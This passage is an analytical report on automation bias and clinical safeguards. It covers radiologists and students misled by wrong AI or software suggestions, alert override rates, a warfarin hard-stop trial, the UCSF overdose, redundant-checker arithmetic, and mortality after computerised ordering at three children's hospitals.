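Including commission errors lowers the break-even point. For every 100 cases, the students made a total of 13.6 errors with correct support, 56.5 with no support and 142.1 with incorrect support. The last figure can exceed 100 because students could make both kinds of error in the same case. The break-even point is then (56.5 − 13.6) ÷ (142.1 − 13.6), or about 33 per cent.

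A system that is wrong far less often than this will help on average, but its failures will still go unnoticed. Suppose the support is wrong in 5 per cent of 1,000 cases, each containing a dangerous drug. Unaided students would miss 491 of the drugs and students with support about 118, so a hospital that compared the totals would rightly conclude that the system was a success. But in the 50 cases where the support was wrong, students with support would miss about 39 drugs, compared with about 25 for unaided students. The system would therefore expose about 14 patients to errors that a student working alone would have caught, but the totals would not show this because the system would also protect nearly 390 other patients.

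The break-even figures are not safety margins, because every case in the experiment contained a dangerous drug, which made correct alerts unusually valuable. If only one list in ten contained such a drug, correct alerts would prevent about 4 missed errors per 100 lists. If doctors believed false alerts as often as the students did, false alerts on 7 of those lists would cause about 4 patients to go without a drug they needed. The calculation also treats all errors as equal, although giving a lethal drug is usually worse than withholding a useful one.

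People would also behave differently if the error rate changed. The students had heard that the alerts were highly accurate. Doctors whose system was wrong in a third of cases would presumably stop trusting it, and then make fewer commission errors but ignore more correct alerts. Lyell and colleagues add that the students had little experience and that their mistakes had no consequences, so the experiment cannot show how large the effect is in real hospitals.

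### Radiologists and false suggestions

Inexperience might explain much of what the students did, so experiments on qualified doctors are important. Radiology suits such experiments well, because researchers can show the same images to many doctors and already know the right answers.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing how suspicious a breast image looks. An artificial intelligence (AI) program appeared to suggest a grade for each image. In fact the program was a sham. The researchers had chosen the suggestions, and made the first ten correct to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The results, published in 2023, varied with experience:

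| Readers | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Thomas Dratsch said he had expected an effect on newer radiologists but was surprised to find one in this group.

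The drop seems larger than the harm the wrong suggestions did. The radiologists never graded the images without suggestions, so part of the drop may reflect how much the right suggestions helped. If the inexperienced readers would have scored 60 per cent unaided, for instance, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20. The experiment still shows that radiologists rely heavily on such suggestions.

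*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings of brain scans with and without a program's marks. Nine readers each looked at 20 scans twice, once under each condition. On some scans, the program had marked harmless features as aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 with them. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, while very experienced readers gave this rating 19 times in both conditions.

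Thirty readings per group are too few to prove that wrong output doesn't mislead experts, and it did mislead Dratsch's experts. The tasks may explain the difference. A specialist can check a mark on a blood vessel by examining that vessel, but a BI-RADS grade sums up a judgement about the whole image, so checking it means making the judgement again. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) proposes a similar explanation for why AI has helped more with some tasks than others, but notes that nobody has tested it.

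### When the program marks nothing

A missing mark gives the reader nothing to inspect, so it is closer than a false mark to the silent errors in hospital record systems. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied both kinds of mistake with a commercial program. Ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with the program's marks. The researchers chose the set to include 14 cancers that the program had missed and 14 images on which it had raised a false alarm.

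The readers' median sensitivity on the missed cancers (the share they detected) fell from 71 per cent without the program to 39 per cent with it. In a set of 14 cancers, that is a fall from about ten to between five and six. Lack of skill cannot explain the result, because the same readers had found most of these cancers by themselves six weeks earlier.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib's team concluded that readers searched less when the program had failed to highlight the right area. The eye-tracking data support this only in part. On the missed cancers, the readers' gaze settled on a point 0.44 times a second with the program and 0.47 times without it, a drop of about 6 per cent, while detection fell by nearly half. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* says that the visual search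 contracted, which is true, but so small a contraction seems unlikely to explain the whole loss. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the program had not marked it.

On the 14 false alarms, however, the readers did better with the program, correctly clearing 39 per cent of the images, compared with 21 per cent without it. An editorial in the journal *Radiology* said this was a sign that experienced readers judge false marks well. The order of the readings may also explain the result. The readers always worked without the program first, and if they had become less inclined to report cancer by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and also cleared more healthy women. Reversing the order for half of the readers would have tested this.

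Taib's team also reported that eye movements changed only when the program was wrong. Readers had no way to distinguish a missed cancer from a healthy breast that the program had correctly left unmarked, so the change cannot mean that they sensed its mistakes. The set contained only six such healthy cases, so the study could easily have failed to detect the same change in them.

These findings are consistent with evidence that such programs help overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and distinguished the two groups better with AI support than without it. A week after Taib's study appeared, the same journal published another in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists. The results of a large Swedish screening trial,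 discussed later, also favoured AI. Averages like these include the cases in which the program was wrong, but, like the 14 patients in the earlier example, those cases are too few to change the average much.

### Advice from language models

A language model gives its advice in fluent sentences, often with reasons, and Sánchez suspects that this makes wrong advice more convincing. Sánchez reviews a trial by Qazi and colleagues that tested whether training protects doctors from wrong advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The researchers randomly split them into two groups and gave both six written cases with optional suggestions from a model. One group received the suggestions unaltered, while the other received suggestions with serious clinical errors inserted in three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the first.

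In the trial, 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors from accepting wrong output. The trial included no untrained doctors, who might have done worse, so it doesn't show that training is useless.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct output. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4. Their median scores were almost the same, 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers suggested that some doctors had asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions, but they did not test either idea.

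Lyell's students followed false alerts and overrode correct ones in the same session. Both these doctors and the students had difficulty telling right advice from wrong, which is a different problem from trusting computers too much. People who trust computers too much could learn to trust them less, but if they trusted all advice less, they would also reject more of the advice that is right.

### Loss of skill

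In these experiments, people performed worse while a machine was giving them wrong advice. Using a good machine for long enough may also make people worse at working without one. Sánchez found only one study that tested this directly. Budzyń and colleagues examined the records of four Polish centres that had introduced an AI program for colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The program highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres continued to do some colonoscopies without it, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before the program was introduced with those from the three months after.

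Before the program arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unassisted examinations (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6 percentage points. If the two groups of patients were alike, about one patient in 17 left with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier.

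The doctors may not have lost any skill. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the season, the mix of patients or the choice of who was examined without AI could have changed. The fall in performance persisted after the researchers adjusted for some of these differences, but three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. A lapse of attention is at least as plausible, because a doctor used to seeing suspicious spots highlighted may wait for highlights even when working without AI. Better habits might correct inattention faster than practice could restore a lost skill.

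Either explanation matters for silent errors because the clinician's own knowledge is often the only independent check on the computer, as it was for the VA doctor who questioned a woman's prescription. If clinicians lose that knowledge or stop applying it, errors that someone would once have noticed become silent, even with the same software.

### Whether deference is a fault

Some evidence suggests that people treat machines like other advisers, although the name "automation bias" implies otherwise. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, also reviewed by Sánchez, physicians received wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Much of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary influence of any adviser who seems competent.

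Doctors may even be more likely to reject a machine's mistakes than a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an experiment in which a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either a radiologist or an AI program. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader overturned it were about twice as high if it came from the program. The second readers may have distrusted AI, or the program's mistakes may have been easier to recognise because radiologists with similar training are likely to be misled by the same images. In the latter case, a second radiologist would not be a fully independent check on the first.

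Deferring to an accurate system can also be reasonable, because checking takes time. Suppose that one drug list in ten contains a serious error, and that the software flags 95 per cent of these errors. Then one list in 200 contains an error that the software has missed. A doctor who finds half of such errors unaided would have to search 400 lists to catch one. At five minutes a list, that would take more than 33 hours. A busy doctor who skips the search is not obviously irrational, and may do more good by spending the time with patients. But a hospital that processes 100,000 lists a year would have about 500 errors with no alert, and its doctors could have caught 250 of them. A choice that is sensible for each doctor therefore adds up to a problem that only the hospital can detect, by counting the missed errors.

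This defence does not fit every case. It assumes that checking takes a lot of effort, but the nurse at the drug cabinet had already noticed the disagreement and needed only to resolve it. It also assumes that users know roughly how accurate the system is. According to PSQH, technology improves decisions only if users' trust closely matches its reliability. The Therac-25 operators had learned from experience to ignore the machine's stoppages. They had a good idea of how often it stopped for trivial reasons, but did not know that it could give an overdose.

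Another objection is that the experiments contain far more errors than practice does. The support was wrong in half of the cases where Lyell's students received it, in 12 of Dratsch's last 40 images and in 28 of Taib's 60. Results from such sets cannot show how many patients are harmed. If a program misses only a few cancers, even a large drop in clinicians' detection of those cancers affects few women.

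But the abundance of errors could also make the experiments understate how readily people accept any single error, because participants who see many wrong suggestions have more chances to become suspicious. Lyell and colleagues cite research showing that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so users are least prepared for the failures of the most reliable systems. In a study cited by PSQH, half of the users noticed none of the failures that researchers introduced during a typical working day. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate how often wrong output misleads clinicians, but they do not establish whether a clinician who meets a rare error in practice is more or less likely than an experimental participant to believe it.

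### Attempts to make people check

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce automation bias, with little success so far. Lyell and colleagues list training about the bias, on-screen prompts to verify, and deliberate exposure to the machine's failures. PSQH nevertheless recommends letting trainees experience failures, such as an important alert that does not appear, because PSQH says this encourages critical thinking. Such training is inexpensive and may help some people, but the evidence for it is mixed. Dratsch suggested showing radiologists the program's confidence in each suggestion. That could direct their attention to doubtful cases, but it would not help when the program makes an error with high confidence.

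Another approach is for clinicians to reach their own conclusion before they see the computer's. Lyell and colleagues want doctors to search for errors as if no alerts existed, so that the software independently checks their work instead of replacing it. Sánchez proposes that doctors list the possible diagnoses before consulting an AI system, though nobody has measured whether this improves their decisions. Some indirect support comes from studies by Kate Goddard and colleagues, in which clinicians saw advice after reaching an answer. According to PSQH, they abandoned correct decisions for wrong advice 6 to 11 per cent of the time. Lyell's students followed false alerts much more often, although the studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

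Having clinicians decide before the computer responds is not enough, because people may check less when they know another check will follow. In Lyell's experiment, alerts appeared only after students had entered a drug, yet the students missed dangerous drugs more often when they expected the software to check their work. The junior doctors at Koppel's teaching hospital had described the same habit with allergy checks.

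## How added alerts, stops and checks can create new errors

When a computer system harms a patient, the hospital or the manufacturer usually adds a safeguard, such as a warning on the screen, a block on the order or a second signature. If people check less carefully because they expect another check, the safeguard protects patients less than intended. Even when people check carefully, a safeguard can cause harm by delaying a drug that the patient needs or by malfunctioning. Safety researchers disagree about how often these problems outweigh the benefits.

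### Too many alerts

An alert can make a silent error visible only if somebody reads it, and hospital staff receive more alerts than they can read carefully. AHRQ's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) cites a study in which the monitors at 66 intensive care beds gave more than 2 million warnings in a month. It gives the rate as 187 warnings per patient per day, but 2 million a month over 66 beds is about 1,000 per bed per day. The smaller figure probably counts only audible warnings. Most such warnings have no clinical importance, so staff learn to dismiss them and then dismiss some of the important ones too.

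Two recent reviews estimate how often prescribers override warnings about potentially dangerous drug interactions. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, put the rate at 79.8 per cent. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) puts it at 90 per cent and reports that it stayed high even where hospitals had greatly reduced the number of alerts. Rates in the studies that O'Sullivan and her co-authors collected ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent, so neither average is a good estimate for any particular hospital.

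A high override rate does not prove that anything is wrong. Suppose that 5 of every 100 alerts matter. A doctor who heeds those 5 and 5 others has an override rate of 90 per cent and has missed nothing. A doctor who dismisses 90 at random has the same override rate but will usually dismiss 4 or 5 of the 5 that matter. Researchers can tell these doctors apart only by judging each override. In studies that did this, the share of overrides considered inappropriate ranged from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent, according to O'Sullivan and colleagues. Either the alerts must differ greatly between hospitals or the researchers must have used very different standards. Only 5 of the 44 studies in that review looked at what happened to patients.

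Alert fatigue is a popular but vague idea. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews that reported figures on alerts, and found only one that specified how to tell whether fatigue was present. They argue that fatigue should make people ignore every kind of alert at similar rates. In one study they discuss, drug-interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides overall, which suggests that doctors misjudged those alerts in particular. Cutting the number of alerts would not correct a misjudgement, and might remove warnings that doctors need. Ray and colleagues would diagnose fatigue only from a lasting fall in appropriate responses compared with an earlier baseline.

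A 2017 primary care study summarised by AHRQ found that clinicians overrode more alerts when one patient set off several, but not when their overall workload was heavier. The cause seems to be crowding more than tiredness, with the one serious warning about a patient appearing among several trivial ones.

Hospitals and software developers have known for years that added alerts can create errors, but they have a legal reason to keep them. If a doctor dismisses a warning and the patient is harmed, the record shows that the system gave the warning. Without that warning, the patient's lawyers could blame the developer for removing it. AHRQ cites a 2016 commentary that found developers reluctant to remove alerts for this reason.

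### Stops that block needed treatment

Another response to overrides is to make an alert harder to dismiss. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, published in 2010. They chose the combination of warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic sold as Bactrim or Septra. Taking both is well known to make bleeding much more likely.

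The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to a new alert or to the hospitals' existing arrangement, which relied on pharmacists to intervene. The new alert appeared when a clinician ordered one of the drugs for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both at once. According to HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations*, the clinician then saw a window with a message that the system could not process the order. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could still place the order if they certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

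The researchers counted a response as "desired" if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts with the new stop (57.2 per cent) and 20 of 148 without it (13.5 per cent). The university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because four patients in the group with the new stop had waited for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None came to harm. Strom found this ironic because the same board had at first refused to approve the trial, thinking the stop so certain to work that it would be unethical to deny it to the control group.

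The trial's measure of success counted delays to necessary orders as well as the prevention of dangerous ones. If a patient needed both drugs, and the doctor gave up at the pop-up and tried again an hour later, the result counted as a desired response. About 300 patients a year at Penn's hospitals still receive both drugs, some of them for good reason, such as certain HIV patients.

It is debatable whether the stop did more harm than good. At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have had the desired response. With the stop, 111 did, so it held back roughly 85 more orders. If more than about one in 20 of those orders would have led to a serious bleed, the stop prevented more bleeds than it caused delays, of which there were four, and a bleed is usually worse than a delay that hurts nobody. But the published results do not include bleeding. Pharmacists may also have talked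 some doctors in the control group out of the combination after the ten minutes, which would make the stop's true advantage smaller.

The ethics board knew about the four delays because researchers were monitoring the trial. On an ordinary ward, a blocked order can easily become a silent error. If the order never goes through, the drug does not appear on the patient's list, and the next doctor cannot tell from the list that anyone tried to prescribe it. After the trial, the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist telephone the prescriber. Strom concluded that hospitals should test such features as they test drugs, because both have side effects.

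### An overdose that passed every check

The same antibiotic was involved in an overdose at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) in 2013. A 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease had come in for a routine colonoscopy and was supposed to take one 160 mg tablet that evening. The unit on the ordering screen was set to milligrams per kilogram, which EyeWorld describes as the default for children under 40 kg. The software therefore multiplied 160 mg by the boy's weight in kilograms and produced an order for 38.5 tablets of 160 mg each.

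Accounts differ on whether the doctor or the pharmacist entered the dose in the wrong unit. The software gave the doctor an overdose alert when she signed the order. She had a long list of tasks and other sick children to see, and assumed the alert was another unimportant warning. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to AHRQ. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) adds that the system did not distinguish a grave error from a trivial one. A pharmacist also had to check the order, and approved it.

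The order then went to a robot, which packed 38 tablets for one child. UCSF (2011) had announced two years earlier that its new pharmacy machines would pick, package and dispense individual doses directly from electronic orders. A person counting out that many tablets might have stopped to ask why.

The last check was a bar-code scan by the boy's nurse, who had worked at the hospital for ten months. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to her and that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the first tablet instead, and the computer confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was taking part in a research study, then gave him the tablets. Staff discovered the error only when he complained of anxiety and of feeling "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology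 in Healthcare* (2016). He later had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived.

The robot and the scanner only compared the tablets with the order, and the tablets matched it, so neither machine could have caught the mistake. Each still made the dose look more official. The nurse was the last independent check because she knew roughly what a normal dose looked like, but the scan overcame her doubt. Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician who wrote a book about the case, told The World that people defer to technology because "we've gotten so used to it being righter than we are".

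Each checker in the overdose case seems to have relaxed because the others existed, but a single case cannot prove it. Nobody knows whether the pharmacist would have examined the order more closely without the alert, or whether the nurse would have called someone without the scanner. A paper order would probably have avoided the original mistake. Seegert reports Wachter's view that it would have listed the drug, the number of pills and how often to take them, which leaves no unit to get wrong.

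### When two checkers are worse than one

Adding a second checker can let more errors through if each checker relaxes because the other is there. Suppose that two checkers miss errors independently. If both are careful and each misses 1 error in 100, only 1 error in 10,000 gets past both. If both relax and each misses 1 error in 5, then 1 in 25 gets past both, which is four times as many as one careful checker would miss alone.

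Suppose a checker working alone misses a share *m* of errors, and each of two independent checkers misses a share *r*. Together the two miss *r*², so they do worse than the single checker when *r* is greater than the square root of *m*. If the single checker misses 1 error in 100, two checkers do worse when each misses more than 1 in 10.

The result also depends heavily on whether the misses are independent. Two pharmacists with the same training, reading the same screen, will tend to overlook the same things. The right-hand column below shows what happens if the second checker misses half of the errors that got past the first:

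| Each checker misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, if the second repeats half of the first's misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 40 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 10 |

With this much overlap, two fully careful checkers are only twice as good as one, and they do worse if they relax even slightly. Three independent checkers who each miss 1 in 5 errors let through 1 in 125, which is barely better than the careful checker alone. If adding the third person makes everyone miss 1 in 4, they let through 1 in 64.

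Because of the square root, the condition is harder to meet for good checkers than for poor ones. Someone who misses half of all errors alone would have to miss more than about 70 per cent when paired before the pair did worse. In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students missed 49.1 per cent of dangerous drugs without software support and 77.8 per cent when they wrongly believed that the software was checking too. Two independent checkers who each missed 77.8 per cent would together miss about 61 per cent, which is still worse than one unsupported student. The comparison is loose, because false alerts may also have misled the students, and people may trust a colleague less than software. Still, it is realistic that checkers would relax enough for a pair to do worse than one person.

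### Safeguards with faults of their own

Some safeguards fail even when everyone is paying attention. Leveson observes that many, and perhaps most, errors in working software are in the error-handling routines. These routines seldom run, so she recommends writing them first to give them the most use. Both of the known Therac-25 faults fit this description. At Tyler, the program stopped checking too early for the operator's corrections, and at Yakima it skipped its check on the turntable.

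Two safeguards that each work correctly can also interfere with each other. AHRQ's *Orders on file but no labs drawn* summarises a case that Richard Schreiber, Dean Sittig, Joan Ash and Adam Wright published in 2017. Two patients did not have blood drawn on time, although their tests appeared on the ordering screen. The hospital had connected its ordering system to a separate laboratory system that cancelled duplicate orders to spare patients unnecessary blood tests, but the laboratory system did not send the cancellations back to the ordering system. Testing before the launch had revealed the cancellations, but staff thought they would cause no trouble because an alert in the new ordering system would keep doctors from placing duplicates.

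In one of the two cases, the trouble began when staff entered orders almost simultaneously. In the other, a clinician was managing the orders sensibly but did not know about the missing messages. Tidying up orders in such a system could cause an error. Suppose a doctor accidentally orders the same test twice, and the laboratory system cancels the second order, but her screen still shows both. She cancels the first. Her screen now shows one active order, and the laboratory has none. Either cancellation alone would have left exactly one test.

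Alerts can also contain mistakes. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists faulty logic, wrong medical content and conflicts between alerts with the same trigger. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions. Some produced false alarms, and others suppressed alerts that should have appeared. A common cause was a list that wrongly included ways of taking a drug that don't carry it through the whole body. For example, an alert might remind doctors to give certain heart patients a beta blocker. If its list of beta blockers includes eye drops, the system counts a patient who uses the drops for glaucoma as already treated, and the reminder never appears.

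Users are less likely to report a missing alert than a false alarm, because they may not know that an alert was due. Faults that suppress alerts should therefore last longer and be under-represented in collections of known malfunctions. A 2016 analysis by Wright and others, quoted in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, concluded that malfunctions were widespread and that hospitals' testing and monitoring did not catch them before they reached users. In some newer safety-critical systems that Leveson has reviewed, an operator could also switch off a working alarm, and the next operator would see no sign of it.

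### Perrow, Sagan and Bainbridge

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will have accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. They are also tightly coupled, so events follow one another too quickly or rigidly for anyone to step in. Adding a safeguard to such a system gives it one more part that can interact with the others. Perrow's examples include the Fermi nuclear reactor near Detroit, where the builders added a piece of metal late in construction as a safety measure. In 1966 the metal came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

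By these definitions, the duplicate-order case was complex but loosely coupled, because staff had hours to notice that nobody had drawn the blood. The Therac-25 was also complex, but it was tightly coupled because it could deliver a fatal dose in 0.3 seconds.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He describes an American bomber that circled near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base or its communications had merely failed. In January 1968 a bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. There was no nuclear explosion, but one close to the base would have cut off contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as a Soviet attack would. Headquarters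 could then have mistaken an accident with the backup for an attack, which is the kind of false alarm the backup was meant to prevent.

In a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, Sagan described how adding backups can reduce safety. A single cause may disable several backups at once, people may leave the work to one another, and an organisation that feels protected may take greater risks. The relaxed checkers in the calculation above leave the work to one another, and the overlap in its right-hand column has the same effect as a single cause that disables several backups.

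The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because they regard people as unreliable, and then rely on people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and the skills they need to take over fade without practice. A designer can add an alarm to do the watching, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. She also pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Her argument suggests that the most reliable systems need the most investment in training, but a hospital with a limited budget is likely to do the opposite.

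These theories explain past accidents better than they predict new ones. An investigator who knows how a disaster ended can nearly always find a complicated interaction behind it, and can describe almost any large organisation as complex and tightly coupled. Perrow's theory also does not quantify the complexity a particular safeguard adds, so it cannot be used to predict when adding another will do more harm than good.

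### The case for safeguards

Published cases make safeguards look worse than they are, because nobody writes a case report about an overdose that a pharmacist stopped. At the teaching hospital that Koppel and colleagues studied, pharmacists rejected about 4 per cent of orders. In a hospital with 100,000 orders a year, that would be 4,000 rejections, many of them no doubt trivial, while critics can point to a handful of famous failures. Wachter, whose account made the San Francisco overdose well known, still said in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) that medicine is far safer with computers than without them.

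Overlapping human checks can also work well. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at Berkeley, studied air traffic control and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers, where mistakes can kill people within seconds. They attributed the good safety records they found partly to crews constantly watching and correcting each other. In his book, Sagan weighs their view against Perrow's and sides mostly with Perrow, but both sides can cite the fact that no nuclear weapon detonated by accident in the decades the book covers.

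Physical interlocks are the best evidence for adding safeguards. The Therac-20's circuits, for example, made the Tyler fault harmless. Such an interlock does not depend on anyone's attention, so it does not become less reliable after repeated false alarms or when an operator is also watching. Anaesthetic machines have long had pins that fit only the holes in the matching gas cylinder, so tired staff cannot connect nitrous oxide in place of oxygen.

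For such devices, the favourable version of the calculation is nearly right. If software lets through one dangerous setting in 10,000 and an independent circuit fails to stop one in 1,000 of those, a patient is exposed once in 10 million times. This multiplication holds only for hazards that the circuit can detect. AECL ignored that limit when it claimed an improvement of five orders of magnitude. Within the limit, Perrow's objection has little force, because a simple switch with one job has few ways to interact with other parts. The loose metal in the Fermi reactor was also physical, but it could interfere with the process it was there to protect because it sat in the path of the coolant.

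### What separates the features that help

How independent a check was explains much of why it succeeded or failed. The Therac-20's circuits monitored the beam itself, whereas the San Francisco scanner compared the tablets with an order that was already wrong.

The harm that stopping can cause matters just as much. Leveson recommends making it easy to reach a safe state and hard to leave it. This works for a radiation machine, where switching off the beam is nearly always safe and the patient can come back tomorrow, but not for warfarin, because a patient who needs the drug is in danger without it. Strom's alert effectively stopped orders, but neither blocking nor allowing them was safe for every patient. Someone who knows the patient needs to resolve an alert about such a drug quickly, and the pharmacist's telephone call makes this possible.

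Some checks that require people to act have also had good results. At a hospital in the Bronx, emergency staff had to type the patient's initials and year of birth before placing an order. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that near-miss orders for the wrong patient fell by 35 per cent during an eight-week period. Typing the details requires more thought than clicking "OK", and a wrong entry delays the order by only a few seconds. But the researchers identified near misses by counting orders that clinicians withdrew and then placed again. That count falls whether staff make fewer mistakes or notice fewer of them, so it cannot rule out that the prompt made people less watchful afterwards.

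A safeguard does not have to interrupt anyone. In *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*, Horng, Joseph and colleagues (2019) studied a visual aid on the ordering screen that helped staff avoid duplicate orders. Unintended duplicates fell by 49 per cent for laboratory tests and 40 per cent for scans, but did not clearly change for drugs. The study compared periods before and after the aid was introduced, so something else may have contributed. Unlike an alert, the aid gave doctors information while they were still deciding, and they lost nothing by ignoring it.

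AHRQ recommends reserving interruptive alerts for serious dangers and tailoring them to the patient data already in the computer. For example, a warning that a drug can damage the kidneys could appear only for patients whose test results put them at high risk. Aircraft designers already limit cockpit alerts to serious matters. The gains in medicine have been modest so far. A VA programme that followed these principles and trained doctors to manage their alerts achieved only a small reduction in alerts.

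Staff also need to be able to stop a process easily. Seegert reports that Wachter wants hospitals to let anyone halt a treatment that seems wrong, without fear of looking incompetent. The San Francisco nurse did not want to disturb a busy colleague over a dose the computer had confirmed. Waiting a few minutes for an answer would almost certainly not have harmed the boy, since the tablet was one of his routine evening medicines.

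## Whether computerised ordering has made hospitals safer overall

Computerised ordering creates new errors, but it also prevents old ones, such as misread handwriting and overlooked allergies. To learn which effect is larger, researchers have to compare the total harm to patients with and without it. Deaths are a crude measure of harm, but they are useful for studying silent errors because a hospital records a death even if nobody learns that a wrong order caused it.

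### Three children's hospitals

Doctors at three American children's hospitals compared deaths before and after they introduced order entry. All three had bought their software from Cerner, yet deaths rose in Pittsburgh, did not rise in Seattle and fell at Stanford.

| Hospital and year of introduction | Patients studied | Died before | Died after | How the hospital introduced the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
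| Pittsburgh, 2002 | 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals | 2.80% | 6.57% | Throughout the hospital in six days |
| Seattle, 2003 | 2,533 intensive care patients | 4.22% | 3.46% | After studying Pittsburgh's problems |
| Stanford, 2007 | Nearly 100,000 discharges | 1.01% | 0.72% | With extensive changes to the standard software |

The Pittsburgh doctors had expected the system to save lives. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) counted 39 deaths among 1,394 children in the 13 months before it was introduced and 36 among 548 in the five months after. At the earlier rate, about 15 of those 548 children would have died. After adjusting for other risk factors, the researchers found that the odds of death were 3.28 times the earlier level (95 per cent confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). The unadjusted odds ratio was about 2.4,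 so adjustment made the difference larger, and the risk factors the researchers measured cannot explain it.

In *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006) compared the 13 months before and after the change in Seattle. Deaths fell slightly, but this could easily have been due to chance. They also looked at the first five months, the period that Han's team had studied, and again found no rise. All of Pittsburgh's patients had come from other hospitals, but only 284 of Seattle's had. The published death rates for this Seattle group, 9.6 and 6.29 per cent, match 12 deaths among 125 children before the change and 10 among 159 after it. With counts this small, the true change in the odds of death could lie anywhere between a fall of about three-quarters and a rise of about one half. Seattle's figures are hard to reconcile with a threefold rise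 there, but they cannot exclude a smaller one.

Christopher Longhurst and colleagues published the Stanford results in 2010. After adjustment, the death rate had fallen by 20 per cent. In its announcement, *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality Associated With Physician* (2010), Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford equated this to 36 fewer deaths over 18 months. The confidence interval for the reduction ran from 0.8 to 40 per cent, so the data are also compatible with almost no effect.

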